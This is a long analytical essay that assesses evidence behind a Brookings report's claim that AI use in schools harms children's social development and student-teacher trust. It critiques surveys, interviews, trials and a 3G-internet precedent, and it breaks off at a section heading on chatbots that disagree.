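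The change also affects students who avoid AI. One interviewee remembered when every class had a busy group on Discord, a chat app, where people asked about homework. Her newer classes still had groups, but hardly anyone wrote in them. Another student used to browse such groups to see what others were asking, but stopped after starting to use ChatGPT. In a quiet group, a student who doesn't use AI has fewer people to ask and fewer old answers to read, and may not realize that many classmates are stuck on the same exercise. Eleven of the 17 interviewees had noticed effects on their community, such as greater isolation.

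Some students, however, reported benefits or only small changes in their own habits. One said that AI saved him from spending whole evenings stuck on a problem, which left more time for the programming he enjoyed. Another said ChatGPT had made his classmates lazier and less social, but when asked about his own habits, he said it had changed them "only a little bit" and that he still compared solutions with friends. If many students see a large change in others and a small one in themselves, interviews about "people" will exaggerate the change.

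Hou and colleagues describe the changes as anecdotal and warn against generalizing from so few students. They also asked students directly how AI had affected their social lives, which prompts people to think of effects. Counting the questions posted in the same courses' chat groups before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be a firmer test.

All 17 participants were university students, and schoolchildren may be affected differently. Chatbots handle programming exercises unusually well, and undergraduates do most of their work outside class, where nobody makes them talk to each other. A teacher of twelve-year-olds can put them in pairs and supervise them. But twelve-year-olds have had less practice at asking for help, so they may lose more if they stop asking.

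In the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 survey, Laird and colleagues found that 38% of high school students would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. This preference doesn't show how many questions students have actually taken to chatbots instead of teachers. Some of those students may be shy ones who previously asked nobody, so for them the chatbot would not be replacing a conversation.

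In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 65% of the American teachers surveyed agreed that AI is hurting students' ability to form real-life relationships, and 17% disagreed. Ipsos questioned 545 teachers, from preschool to twelfth grade, in April and May 2026. Of these, 56% said their students used AI in the classroom on zero days in an average week, so at least 21% must have reported both harm to relationships and no classroom use. They may have noticed the effects of students' AI use at home, or they may have been repeating a worry they had read about.

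Researchers have studied AI's effects on learning more than its effects on relationships at school, but strong evidence from schools is scarce even on learning. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a review that covered more than 800 studies of AI in schools and found only 20 high-quality causal studies of learning outcomes.

### Teachers' doubts about students' work

In interviews for the Brookings report, 16% of teachers called the erosion of trust "a significant concern," according to the article republished by Piedmont Exedra. That is about 19 people if the 16% is a share of the 117 teachers in Brookings' chart, but it may be a share of responses. Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology that the erosion of trust worried her more than any other risk.

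The share was much higher in the Ipsos poll, where 59% of teachers agreed that AI is eroding trust between students and teachers, though only 23% agreed strongly. Another 23% disagreed. The two results may differ mainly because of how the topic came up. Ipsos asked teachers whether they agreed with a statement about trust, and people tend to agree with statements they are shown. Interviewees asked about the risks of AI in general may talk about thinking skills and never mention trust.

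*Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), a National Public Radio story carried by Michigan Public, puts these results under the heading "AI is eroding student-teacher trust," which presents the teachers' opinion as fact. In answer to another question in the poll, 49% of teachers said that trust between teachers and students had got worse over the past ten years. ChatGPT existed for only about a third of that time, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause.

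Winthrop put distrust at 50% on each side. She told the Center for Humane Technology that half of teachers "don't trust that what their students give them is actually their work." Another tip sheet, Brookings' *When teachers lose trust in student work* (2026), gives a similar figure with more careful wording and cites its source, a Center for Democracy and Technology report titled *Up in the Air*. For that report, Dwyer and Laird (2024) surveyed 460 American public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 and found that 52% agreed that generative AI had made them "more distrustful" of whether students' work was their own.

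A teacher can become more distrustful and still trust nearly all her students. If she once believed that 99 essays in 100 were genuine and now believes that 95 are, she could truthfully agree with the survey's statement. The survey took place in November and December 2023, so the figure was two years old when the Brookings report came out. Dwyer and Laird noted that distrust had fallen since the previous school year.

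The problem persisted in 2025. In the Center's newer survey, 71% of the 806 teachers said students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was a student's own. This question was about effort and the earlier one was about trust, so the two percentages don't show a rise.

Distrust was more common at schools that banned generative AI. Dwyer and Laird found it among 69% of teachers there, compared with 48% at schools that permitted AI. A ban makes any use of AI an offense, which gives teachers more to be suspicious about. But schools with more cheating may also have been more likely to ban AI. Teachers at schools with bans did report more students handing in papers written by AI (42%, compared with 30%).

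Teachers may suspect that their hardest-working students used AI. In *AI erodes trust between students and teachers. That’s no small concern* (2026), an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a teacher writes that great student work no longer brings teachers pride or joy, because they now check whether AI wrote it. A boy who uses his teacher's criticism to write a much better second essay has done what Winthrop hopes students will do. If the teacher then accuses him of using AI, he has less reason to try again.

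Software that claims to detect AI writing can make this worse. Suppose a teacher checks 120 essays, 24 of which came from a chatbot, and the software catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 19 chatbot essays and about 5 honest ones, so roughly one accusation in five would be false. If the errors were random, about 40% of students who always did their own work would be flagged at least once in ten essays:

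1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The error rates here are invented, and real errors are probably not random. Winthrop says detection software too often accuses students who are neurodivergent, have learning disabilities or speak several languages. If so, the same children would face suspicion repeatedly. But of the 291 teachers in the Ipsos poll who had tried such software and answered the question, 48% did not rely on it at all to decide whether work was a student's own, and 13% relied on it a lot.

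A student accused of cheating with AI also has to handle a conflict with someone who has much more power. Dwyer and Laird found that 40% of teachers agreed that a student had got into trouble for their reaction when an adult at the school confronted them about AI. Some of those students had presumably cheated and then lost their temper, but others may have been innocent and unable to prove it, since a finished essay seldom shows who wrote it.

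Some teachers now collect better evidence of how students work. In the Ipsos poll, 39% of teachers said they required more assignments to be done by hand because of AI, and 39% required more to be done in class. A teacher who has watched a student write an essay doesn't need to question the student about it afterward.

### Students' doubts about their teachers

Winthrop's other 50% is harder to trace. She told the Center for Humane Technology, without naming a survey, that half of students "say they don't trust their teachers" and think teachers secretly use AI to plan lessons and grade work. The closest results are in Laird and colleagues' report, where 49% of students agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class "is not really doing their job," and 50% agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher.

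Neither statement mentions trust or secrecy. A student could think a teacher who uses AI is taking a shortcut without believing her own teacher does it. She could also feel distant from a teacher she trusts completely, because she spends the lesson looking at a screen. If these results are the source of Winthrop's figure, she has changed their meaning considerably. Parents were as critical as students, with 50% agreeing that teachers who use AI are not really doing their job.

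According to Vilcarino, Winthrop described students' suspicions that teachers don't write their own assignments or grade the work themselves. The Ipsos poll allows a rough check on both suspicions in the United States. It found that 62% of teachers had used AI for their work, and 69% of those, or about 43% of all teachers polled, had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials. A student who suspects that a worksheet came from AI will therefore often be right. Only 15% of the teachers who used AI, about 9% of all those polled, had used it for grading or written feedback. Unless many teachers hid their use from the pollsters, most students who suspect that AI graded their essay are wrong.

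Students can't easily find out whether a teacher has used AI, so openness matters. According to Piedmont Exedra, students trust teachers less when teachers use AI for lesson plans and assignments without saying so. Brookings' tip sheet on when AI helps learning gives the example of a child who suspects AI grading but isn't sure. The child begins to question the feedback and so learns less from it. The doubt causes the harm in this example, which would be the same even if the teacher had written every comment personally.

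Being open about the use of AI may not be enough to reassure students. Winthrop described teachers who let students get AI feedback on a draft before handing it in, because no teacher would have time to comment on drafts for a whole class. Students took this as a lack of care. A comment such as "your second paragraph repeats the first" can help a student improve whether it comes from AI or a teacher, but a teacher's comment also shows that somebody read the essay. Knowing that the teacher took the trouble may make criticism bearable for a student who is hurt by it.

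Students' own use of AI can also lower the value of feedback. In an article on the National Education Policy Center's website, William Liang, then a tenth grader in California, recalls a teacher explaining how to use AI as a "thinking partner" for an essay. While the teacher was still talking, several classmates were generating complete drafts. Liang asks why students who can so easily outsource their work would value a teacher's feedback. Comments on such an essay are about the chatbot's writing, so the student can ignore them without embarrassment.

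The Brookings team also heard about students who trusted a chatbot over their teacher. Winthrop gave the example of a university student who told a professor that her grade was wrong because her answers came from ChatGPT and so had to be right. Winthrop said the team was "hearing that a lot," but she gave no figure. She also described parents who put their child's assignment through ChatGPT and complain to the teacher if it gives a different grade.

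Teachers make mistakes, and a student who politely argues for a higher mark is practicing a useful kind of disagreement. But she needs reasons that the teacher can answer. If she says only that ChatGPT disagrees, the teacher can't change her mind by explaining her mistake, and she learns little about the subject or how to argue.

### Heavier school use and AI companions

The Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 survey is the main source for the claim that students at schools with more AI have more trouble with relationships. Laird and colleagues gave 1,030 high school students a list of ways schools might use AI and counted how many each student reported in their classes. They then compared three groups of roughly equal size.

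| Student's answer | 0–1 school uses | 2–3 school uses | 4–6 school uses | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in class makes me feel less connected to my teacher | 46% | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| I would rather work with AI than a teacher when I don't understand something | 25% | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| I or a friend used AI as a friend or companion | 23% | 38% | 63% | 42% |
| I or a friend used AI for a romantic relationship | 9% | 16% | 32% | 19% |

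The largest differences are in companionship. Students who reported four or more school uses were nearly three times as likely as those who reported one or none to say that they or a friend had used AI as a companion. Counting friends raises all these figures and could also widen the gap between the groups if students at the same school have similar habits.

The feeling of being less connected to a teacher varies much less. Among students who reported one school use or none, 46% already felt this way, though some of them must have been judging something that never happened in their classes and may have been imagining how it would feel. Among students with a disability plan, 57% felt less connected, compared with 46% of other students, although Brookings sees AI as especially useful for students with disabilities. Both can be true, because software that reads a text aloud for a dyslexic student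 may also replace the adult who used to sit beside them.

The table shows positive correlations between the answers. Laird and colleagues questioned each student once and had no control over how much AI a school used, so they can't tell what would have happened to the same students at a school that used less. The students also counted their schools' uses of AI themselves. A student who is fascinated by AI may notice four uses in classes where a classmate notices one, and may also be more likely to have an AI companion, or friends who do, regardless of how much AI the school uses.

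Of the students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% used a device, tool or software that their school provided. Some of them could therefore be reaching a companion through a school laptop, but most didn't say that they used school equipment, and those who did might otherwise have used their phones.

Laird and colleagues write that AI use in schools is "correlated with" greater risks, but they are less careful in a chapter title, where they write that interactions with AI "affect" real-life relationships. Education Week went further, reporting as a finding that AI "is hurting" students' ability to develop meaningful relationships with teachers. This wording has some support, because the 50% who feel less connected blame AI use in class. But that support comes from students' own explanations, and nobody compared their relationships before and after AI arrived.

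### Time saved for students

AI could also bring teachers and students closer by taking over paperwork. Brookings lists time savings among the benefits of AI and expects teachers to spend that time on students. According to the National Public Radio story that GBH carried, the report cites a study in which American teachers who used AI saved nearly six hours a week, or about six weeks over a school year. fitzyhistory identifies the study as a Gallup survey and mentions a British study in which teachers who prepared lessons with ChatGPT cut their planning time by 31% with no loss of quality.

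The teachers in the Ipsos poll reported saving much less time. Of those who had used AI for their work, 8% saved more than five hours a week, 14% saved three to five hours, 34% saved one to two, 29% saved less than one and 14% saved none. Taking the middle of each range, and six hours for the top group, gives an average of about 1.7 hours. The polls may have counted different users, since Ipsos included anyone who had ever used AI for teaching. Divided among 25 students, 1.7 hours a week is only about four minutes each.

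Teachers could also use the time AI saves them for other things, such as doing more paperwork or going home earlier. In Laird and colleagues' survey, 55% of teachers agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students. Agreement ranged from 33% among those who used AI in two ways or fewer to 74% among those who used it in seven or more. The heaviest users know most about the effects, but they are also the most likely to have kept using AI because they liked it.

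Most teachers in the survey saw more time for students, while half of the students felt less connected, and both could be right. A teacher who sets 25 students to work with an AI program can spend twenty minutes with one who is struggling with fractions. That student gets more of the teacher's attention than before, and the other 24 get less. Observers could check this by timing how long each student talks with the teacher in lessons with and without AI.

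AI can also assist a conversation without replacing either person. Winthrop praised research at Stanford on online tutoring for students who are far behind. The student talks to a human tutor by video while AI tries to identify what the student has misunderstood and tells the tutor, which especially helps new tutors. The student still has to explain their thinking to a person and hear from them when it's wrong.

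Teachers could use AI in group discussion in much the same way. A history teacher might give four students a chatbot's account of a battle that contains one serious error and ask them to agree on where it is. They would have to listen to one another and defend their choices, and someone would have to admit they were wrong. If each student had a chatbot open, they could ask it to find the error and finish in a minute without talking.

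## Does AI use in school cause the harm?

Students who report more AI in their classes also report more AI companionship, but that correlation doesn't show whether school use does any harm. AI in school would harm social development only if four things were true: children use AI widely, it replaces or distorts some of their dealings with people, the lost practice leaves them with weaker social skills, and AI in school adds to the effect of the AI they already use at home.

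### The evidence for each step

Surveys in several countries have found that many children use AI, but far fewer use it in the ways that worry Brookings most, such as confiding in an AI companion.

The evidence that AI replaces people is mixed. Some young people take serious matters to a chatbot, but most still go to a person first. The evidence that AI distorts how people treat each other includes randomized experiments on making up after a conflict. These experiments are good evidence of cause, but they involved only adults.

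A Swedish experiment published in September 2026 involved much younger participants. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University gave 21 questions to children aged six and eight. For each question, the child could ask either a parent, who was on the phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad. Only the chosen source would answer. The children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent for questions about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

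The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterward. Their experiment is good evidence that young children will ask a machine social questions when it is as easy to reach as a parent. But at home the parent is often in the same room, and a six-year-old may have no chatbot to ask. Asking a machine is also not necessarily bad for the child, since a sensible answer about a classmate's silence might help the child talk to the classmate.

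Evidence that children lose social skills is much weaker. The Brookings team did not measure anyone's skills, though Winthrop told The 74, in the article reprinted by Piedmont Exedra, that young people who spend a lot of time with AI companions are "de-skilling" in basic human interactions. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of research on 13- to 18-year-olds, leaves open whether teenagers' reliance on chatbots will displace relationships and weaken social skills.

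Research on child development supports the general idea that social skills need practice, but it doesn't show how much practice a child can lose without harm. A boy who argues with his brothers and classmates thirty times a week may be no worse off if a chatbot replaces two of those arguments, but the same loss might harm a boy who has only three.

Effects also tend to shrink as they pass along a chain of causes. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* gives an example from students older than schoolchildren, whom researchers surveyed three times. Students who felt more support from chatbots had slightly more social anxiety at the next survey, even after allowing for how anxious they had been before. One standard deviation more support predicted 0.161 standard deviations more anxiety, and one standard deviation more anxiety predicted 0.232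 standard deviations more loneliness at the following survey. Multiplying the two gives the extra loneliness that support predicts by way of anxiety:

0.161 × 0.232 ≈ 0.037

Together, these two modest links produce a very small effect. In the same study, support also predicted slightly less loneliness more directly. The researchers warn against treating any of these links as causal, since anxious students may be the ones who look for support from AI.

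The main evidence for the claim that school use adds to the harm is the survey that linked the number of school uses to companionship, but it questioned each student only once. Teachers' opinions also support the claim, but many of those teachers had no AI in their own classrooms.

### School use and home use

Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology that much of the current harm to children's social, cognitive and emotional development comes from "extended wild west AI use outside of school." If she is right, much of that harm would continue even if schools stopped using AI.

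To find the effect of school use, researchers would have to compare students who use AI at school and at home with similar students who use it only at home. Comparing AI users with children who never use AI would measure something else, because few teenagers in the countries with survey data avoid AI entirely. If a girl talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening, her school's AI matters only if it changes her evenings or replaces something that happened during the day.

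Light use of AI in class probably takes little time away from social contact. In one of Winthrop's examples of good use, biology students spend ten minutes in a virtual reality headset, exploring a cell and asking questions about it. That is about 2% of a seven-hour school day, and the students may well talk about it afterward. A school where children spend half of every lesson typing to a chatbot would be very different. A survey that counts types of AI use can't distinguish the two schools, because it doesn't record time spent.

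School use could also do harm indirectly, by leading to more personal use at home. Brookings reports in its slides that children move between learning, communication and entertainment, often on the same platform and in the same session. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, November 2026) discussed new research from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and described how a child can start with a simple homework question and end up talking to the chatbot about a problem with a friend. Winthrop noted that the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI had first used ChatGPT for help with homework.

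Homework doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the school sets it but the child does it at home, usually with a general chatbot and no teacher watching. A teacher who tells students to use ChatGPT for an essay may lead some of them to start confiding in it. But many would have found it anyway, and some who began with homework might otherwise have begun with a companion app.

School may also protect children, since they spend much of the day there among people who disagree with them. If those hours make up for evenings spent with a chatbot, then spending some of them on classroom software could do more harm than it would have before chatbots existed. This is the best argument for worrying about even moderate school use, but it too depends on an effect that researchers have not yet measured.

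The evidence is therefore much too weak to show that AI use in school harms social development. It better fits the narrower claim that long, unsupervised use may harm some children, and that schoolwork may be one of the things that lead them to use AI this way.

### Narrow and wide use

The distinction between narrow and wide use is more helpful than the one between school and home, because a student can use a general chatbot in class or a carefully designed tutoring program at home. In the cautious wording of the Brookings slides, benefits "appear to accrue" from narrow use, and risks from wide use.

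The distinction between narrow and wide use is also partly circular. Winthrop describes good narrow use as having vetted content and fitting into good teaching, and almost anything works better under those conditions. Narrow use also differs from wide use in several ways, including how long it lasts, how limited the task is and whether an adult is present. If a child does better with narrow use, nobody can tell which of these helped, so a parent deciding whether to allow a homework chatbot doesn't learn whether to sit with the child or limit the time.

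NPR's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (2026) describes students at a school in Dayton, Ohio, who spent a few weeks talking to Jordan, a chatbot for social and emotional learning. Jordan plays a moody teenager who complains that everything is pointless, and the students try to help. The use was narrow, with a set purpose and school staff nearby, but a sophomore whom NPR calls K still said, "I built a little relationship with him," and compared their chats to texting somebody.

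K's attachment resembles the artificial intimacy that Brookings associates with wide use, but it may also be good for K. Unlike most chatbots, Jordan pretends to have troubles, so K gets practice at listening to somebody who is fed up. That doesn't show whether K has become more patient with classmates, which is presumably what the school cares about.

Narrow use can have drawbacks even when students never touch the software. AI Hub for Education's *Outcomes*, a list from a research repository at Stanford University, summarizes one example, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026). They found that giving teachers an AI support tool lowered students' intrinsic motivation by 0.11 standard deviations. Students rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important. Motivation isn't a social skill, but the result complicates Brookings's view that help for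 teachers is among the clearest benefits of AI.

Wide use can also bring benefits, such as the relief from loneliness that adults felt after talking to an AI companion. The distinction is a rough guide to where trouble is more likely, but it can't replace measuring how a particular use affects particular children.

### Whether the risks differ in nature

One Brookings argument seems to avoid the need for such measurements. Brookings says the risks overshadow the benefits largely because the two differ in nature: the risks undermine children's foundational development and so may keep children from getting the benefits. fitzyhistory calls the benefits "additive" and the risks "foundational."

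The argument explains well why the same tool might help an adult and harm a child. In a passage that fitzyhistory quotes, Burns and colleagues point out that professionals use ChatGPT to speed up work they mastered years ago, while students are still developing the abilities they would be handing over. For example, a lawyer who lets a chatbot draft a letter can still write one, but a twelve-year-old who does the same may never learn how.

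In the slides, Brookings says AI can undermine the relationships and the ability to learn that students need in order to benefit from AI. This argument fits thinking skills better than social ones, because several of the benefits Brookings lists don't depend much on a student's social skills. Software that reads aloud helps a dyslexic student whether or not he gets on with his classmates, and a teacher saves time on worksheets even if the students don't get along. Social skills matter more for personalized feedback, since a student who can't bear correction will learn little from it.

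Even where the link holds, the conclusion depends on how many children suffer harm and how badly. Suppose AI gives every child a benefit worth B, except that a share of children, p, suffer a harm that cancels their whole benefit and does further damage worth H. The average result per child is:

(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is negative only when p is greater than B ÷ (B + H), in which case children would on average be better off without AI. The table gives the share for different amounts of further damage.

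| Further damage to each harmed child | Share harmed before the average turns negative |
|---|---|
| None | Never turns negative |
| Equal to the benefit | More than 50% |
| 5 times the benefit | More than 17% |
| 20 times the benefit | More than 5% |

The top row matters most for the argument. A harm that only blocks AI's benefits can reduce them to zero, but it can't make AI worse than no AI. To conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, Brookings must also show further damage, such as a lasting inability to handle criticism, and show that this damage is large or common. It may be both, but the difference in nature doesn't establish either.

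Someone could reasonably think that a severe harm to one child in a hundred outweighs a small convenience for the other 99, whatever the average effect, and many parents would agree. But to apply that view, we would still need to know whether the harm affects one child in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

How serious the damage is also depends on whether children can recover. According to the National Public Radio story that GBH carried, the report calls the damage AI has already caused "daunting" but "fixable." If a teenager used to flattery can adjust within a term, the further damage is fairly small and "foundational" is misleading.

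If the benefits come mostly from narrow uses of AI, such as reading software, and the risks mostly from wide uses, such as late-night chats with an AI companion, schools could keep the former and discourage the latter. The argument would then justify limits on wide use but not on most narrow use.

The argument does justify some caution before there is data. Harm to an ability that later learning depends on can grow over the years, so a month-long study will miss part of it. If a school would lose little by waiting a year to introduce a chatbot, this could be reason enough to wait. This case for caution is weaker than a finding that the risks already outweigh the benefits.

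### What researchers have measured in schoolchildren

Direct evidence from schools is very limited. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review by AI Hub for Education, covered more than 800 papers and found only 20 strong causal studies. It concluded that AI's effect on students' emotional and social development "remains largely unexamined in the current causal literature." Stanford SCALE adds that most studies of student use cover short interactions, such as help with math problems, and often measure performance while students still have the AI or soon afterward.

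Stanford updated the review in November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe the March results as mixed for students' own use of AI and more promising for educators. Since then, research on student use has grown fastest. Five of the new studies took place in American schools, while the earlier review had found none there. AI Hub for Education cautions against generalizing the update's findings broadly, even across American schools.

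In November 2026, the repository listed 219 studies under social and emotional outcomes. Of the 30 newest, many involve university students, and others propose theories or test software. The first on the list compares ways of building emotional support into AI, but its summary covers only what students learned about the subject. None of the 30 summaries includes a measured change in how schoolchildren make friends, show empathy or handle conflict. Each summary is only a sentence long, so some of the papers may contain more.

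One of the few studies with children tested Tinker Tales, a system for making up stories with AI. Children contributed to the story in 90 to 100% of exchanges when the system asked questions designed to support learning, compared with 37% when it only invited them to elaborate. The way a chatbot asks affects how much a child says to it, but social development depends on how much the child then says to other people.

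*The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (2026), by Tran, Liu and Nguyen, is a systematic review of 65 peer-reviewed papers on AI and social and emotional learning. The reviewers found that many papers praise AI's potential, and that 72% don't discuss any substantive implications for policy. Researchers in the field thus seem more hopeful than the people Brookings interviewed, who tended to be worried. But enthusiasm among researchers who build AI programs for this kind of learning is no better evidence than anxiety among teachers.

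The clearest positive results in children come from trials of AI as a treatment. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* reviews randomized trials in people with conditions such as ADHD and autism. In one, by Miao and colleagues, children with ADHD read with a chatbot that discussed the story with them. They had fewer impulsive outbursts and cooperated more with their parents, and the chatbot worked as well as professional social workers. In another, by Xu and colleagues, drawing therapy with AI reduced defiant behavior and helped children control their emotions.

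Miao and colleagues' result is especially relevant because they looked at how the children behaved with their parents, which shows whether the benefit carried over to people. The result came from a structured activity for children who needed help with self-control, so we can infer little from it about a healthy teenager with an unrestricted chatbot. But it disproves the idea that talking to AI must make children worse at dealing with people.

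The negative results are mostly correlations. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a paper on Snapchat's chatbot My AI, cites a study of Danish high school students. Those who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than nonusers and felt less support from people. The students were surveyed only once, so their loneliness may have come before the chatbot use. In the large Chinese survey, distress also seems to have come first.

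A trial with older students also had a positive result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a 2026 study by Cachia, Zhao and colleagues listed in the Stanford repository, students at several higher-education institutions who were told to use a well-being app reported more resilience, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness. The app was built to encourage contact with others, so it differs from an ordinary AI companion as a tutoring program differs from one that writes essays.

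A school trial large enough to settle the matter would be expensive. Suppose researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. They would need about 1,570 students in each of two groups if they could assign students individually. But classmates influence one another, so they would have to assign whole classes. With 25 students per class and a modest similarity among classmates (a correlation of 0.1), the number needed rises by a factor of 3.4:

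1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

That comes to roughly 5,300 students, or more than 210 classes, in each group. A trial with ten classes could miss an effect that mattered.

### Mobile internet as a precedent

Brookings' strongest evidence that a new technology can weaken children's social ties comes from research on 3G, the mobile network that first made it easy to use the internet on a phone. *3G Internet and Human Capital Development* (Jain and Stemper, 2025) linked maps of 3G coverage to data from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that includes a survey about their lives.

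Jain and Stemper compared places that got 3G earlier with places that got it later. Comparing students who have phones with those who don't would be misleading, because their families differ in other ways. Suppose a country's towns got 3G in 2006 and its villages in 2010. If students' sense of belonging fell by 0.15 points in the towns between the 2003 and 2009 tests, but by 0.05 in the villages, the extra fall of 0.10 is a first estimate of the effect of 3G. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A recession or a new national curriculum would affect towns and villages alike, so its effect would mostly cancel out.

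Jain and Stemper applied this comparison to villages, towns, cities and large cities in each country, 291 places in all. In simplified form, their equation is:

outcome = γ × 3G coverage + student and school characteristics + place + (type of place × year) + (country × year) + error

The main quantity to estimate is γ (gamma), the effect of going from no coverage to full coverage. The term for place removes permanent differences between places, such as better schools in a country's cities. The last two terms before the error term remove changes that affect, for example, towns worldwide or a whole country in a given year.

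| Outcome | Estimated effect of full 3G coverage |
|---|---|
| Mathematics score | −0.07 standard deviations |
| Reading score | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Science score | −0.04 standard deviations |
| Belonging at school and ease of making friends | −0.09 to −0.16 standard deviations |
| Time on the internet | +5 hours a week, about 4 of them outside school |
| Daily use of social media | +17 percentage points |

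The fall in scores equals about a quarter of a year of schooling. The social effects are also modest for any one student, but substantial across millions of students. If the answers follow a bell curve, a student with a median sense of belonging would drop to about the 44th to 46th percentile.

The test score results held up in several checks. Before 3G arrived, scores did not diverge between places that got it early and places that got it late. When Jain and Stemper randomly shuffled the coverage histories among places, only 2 of 600 shuffled estimates were more negative than the real ones. Another method, which uses lightning strikes and older 2G networks to predict where 3G spread, gave larger but much less precise estimates that could not rule out zero effect. The social results have had less testing, and PISA did not include the questions behind them in every country and year.

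By contrast, Jain and Stemper report that a study of a single country, *Impact of 3G Mobile Internet on Education in Brazil* (Bessone and colleagues, 2020), found no significant effect on public school test scores. The study compared municipalities that got 3G at different times. Jain and Stemper argue that their data on individual students are more informative than Brazil's municipal averages. The Brazilian study had no detailed information on students' lives beyond their scores, so it isn't evidence for or against the social findings.

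The precedent supports the general worry about children and AI in one important way, because a technology that teenagers took up mostly in their own time weakened their sense of belonging at school without being designed to. Jain and Stemper's method also captures effects on whole communities. A girl without a phone may find it harder to make friends if everyone around her is on theirs, just as students who avoid AI can suffer when class chat groups go quiet. An experiment that gives chatbots to scattered individuals would miss such effects.

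This evidence supports the worry about AI in school much less. Most of the additional internet use took place outside school, and the increase inside school was too small to distinguish from zero. Jain and Stemper conclude that restricting phones in classrooms may not be enough. Their results are consistent with Winthrop's remark about home use.

Chatbot use also differs from the online activity that increased with 3G. Jain and Stemper found more social media use but no significant change in online chatting or daily gaming, and they suspect that passive viewing did much of the damage. Talking with a chatbot is not passive viewing, though it may also take time from friends. Some chatbot use will replace social media instead of time with people, which could be an improvement.

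Age and income also complicate the comparison. Exposure to 3G lowered test scores mainly at ages 13 to 15. Its effects at younger ages were weak or insignificant, perhaps because few younger children had phones. This does not support fitzyhistory's rule that "the younger the user, the greater the risk." The losses were also concentrated outside the 33 high-income countries, so they may be a poor guide to what will happen in American or British schools.

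Brookings's commentary on the report describes AI's risks as qualitatively different from the challenges of earlier educational technologies, which also weakens the analogy between them. If so, a study of an earlier technology can show that harm is possible, but its estimates can't be applied to AI.

The method may apply to AI better than the results do. ChatGPT became available in most countries at almost the same time, so there are few places to compare. But school districts are adopting AI programs in different years. If researchers surveyed students about friendship and belonging throughout that period, they could compare early and late districts to estimate the effect of school use, even though students everywhere also use AI at home.

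### Penuel's review and other criticism

William Penuel, a professor of learning sciences and human development at the University of Colorado Boulder, published a review of the Brookings report in March 2026. In the National Education Policy Center's summary, he praises the report's breadth and calls it a useful tool for anticipating benefits and harms. On the evidence, he mainly criticizes the report for not systematically weighing it by quality or type, "leaving readers to draw divergent conclusions."

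The evidence on social development would look quite different if each source were weighed separately instead of listed together as support for the claim that AI damages relationships. A randomized experiment on adults is strong evidence of cause, but in the wrong age group. A survey of teenagers covers the right age group but can't establish cause. A teacher's remark shows that somebody is worried. None of the three measures whether a child has become worse at handling a quarrel.

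Burns and colleagues concede in the report that long-term studies are scarce. They also write, in a passage quoted by The 74, that "None of us, not even AI's creators" can predict its dangers or benefits with complete accuracy. In their commentary, they call the report "the opening of a conversation" about whether schools are on the right track.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a systematic review, since waiting for ten years of data would have defeated the purpose of a premortem. But it doesn't fully answer Penuel's *NEPC Review* (2026), because authors can grade evidence even when it is weak. Labeling each risk by whether the evidence for it came from trials, surveys or interviews would have taken little extra research and wouldn't have limited discussion.

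The reply is also hard to reconcile with the main conclusion. Brookings asks whether schools are on the right track and answers that "we find" the risks currently overshadow the benefits. This compares two quantities, and Brookings admits it is uncertain about both. It could have said that the risks worry it more than the benefits impress it, which its interviews would support.

Penuel also finds the report too cautious, because it is reluctant to judge whether future benefits could outweigh the current risks. That reluctance is more defensible than the criticism, because nobody knows how chatbots will behave in five years or how schools will use them, and a firm verdict would have meant guessing. Penuel further objects that the report doesn't make clear who should carry out its 12 recommendations. The separate Brookings recommendations brief partly addresses this, with a heading for who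 can take action.

fitzyhistory, who teaches, thinks the report is too mild. In that newsletter's view, the benefits of AI in education remain largely theoretical while the harms are "concrete and immediate." This is easier to defend for homework than for friendships. A teacher can see that a student has handed in a chatbot's essay, but can't see whether an AI companion has made the student less able to apologize.

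The same post highlights a passage in which Burns and colleagues write that many of the harms, particularly to learning, come largely from adding a transformative technology to school structures that have barely changed since the late nineteenth century. On this account, AI and the way schools work cause the harm together. A student who gets marks only for finished worksheets has a strong incentive to let a chatbot finish them and little reason to ask a classmate for help. Two schools could therefore use the same program and see opposite effects on how much their students talk to each other.

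## Proposed remedies and what is known about them

If two schools can use the same program with opposite effects on how much students talk to each other, better software can only be part of the remedy. Brookings makes 12 recommendations under three pillars: Prosper, about changing how schools teach; Prepare, about teaching people how AI works and planning its use; and Protect, about keeping children safe through product design, laws, purchasing and help for families. Many of them deal mainly with learning, privacy or funding. These measures bear most directly on social development:

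| Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Chatbots that challenge their users | Too little practice at hearing disagreement and criticism |
| Breaks, prompts to ask a person, and no reward for time spent | Attachment and displacement |
| Debates, role play, civic projects and phone limits at school | Less contact with classmates and other people |
| Open conversation at home | Confiding in a chatbot instead of a parent |
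| Safety standards for products that children use | Design that exploits children's feelings |

### Chatbots that disagree

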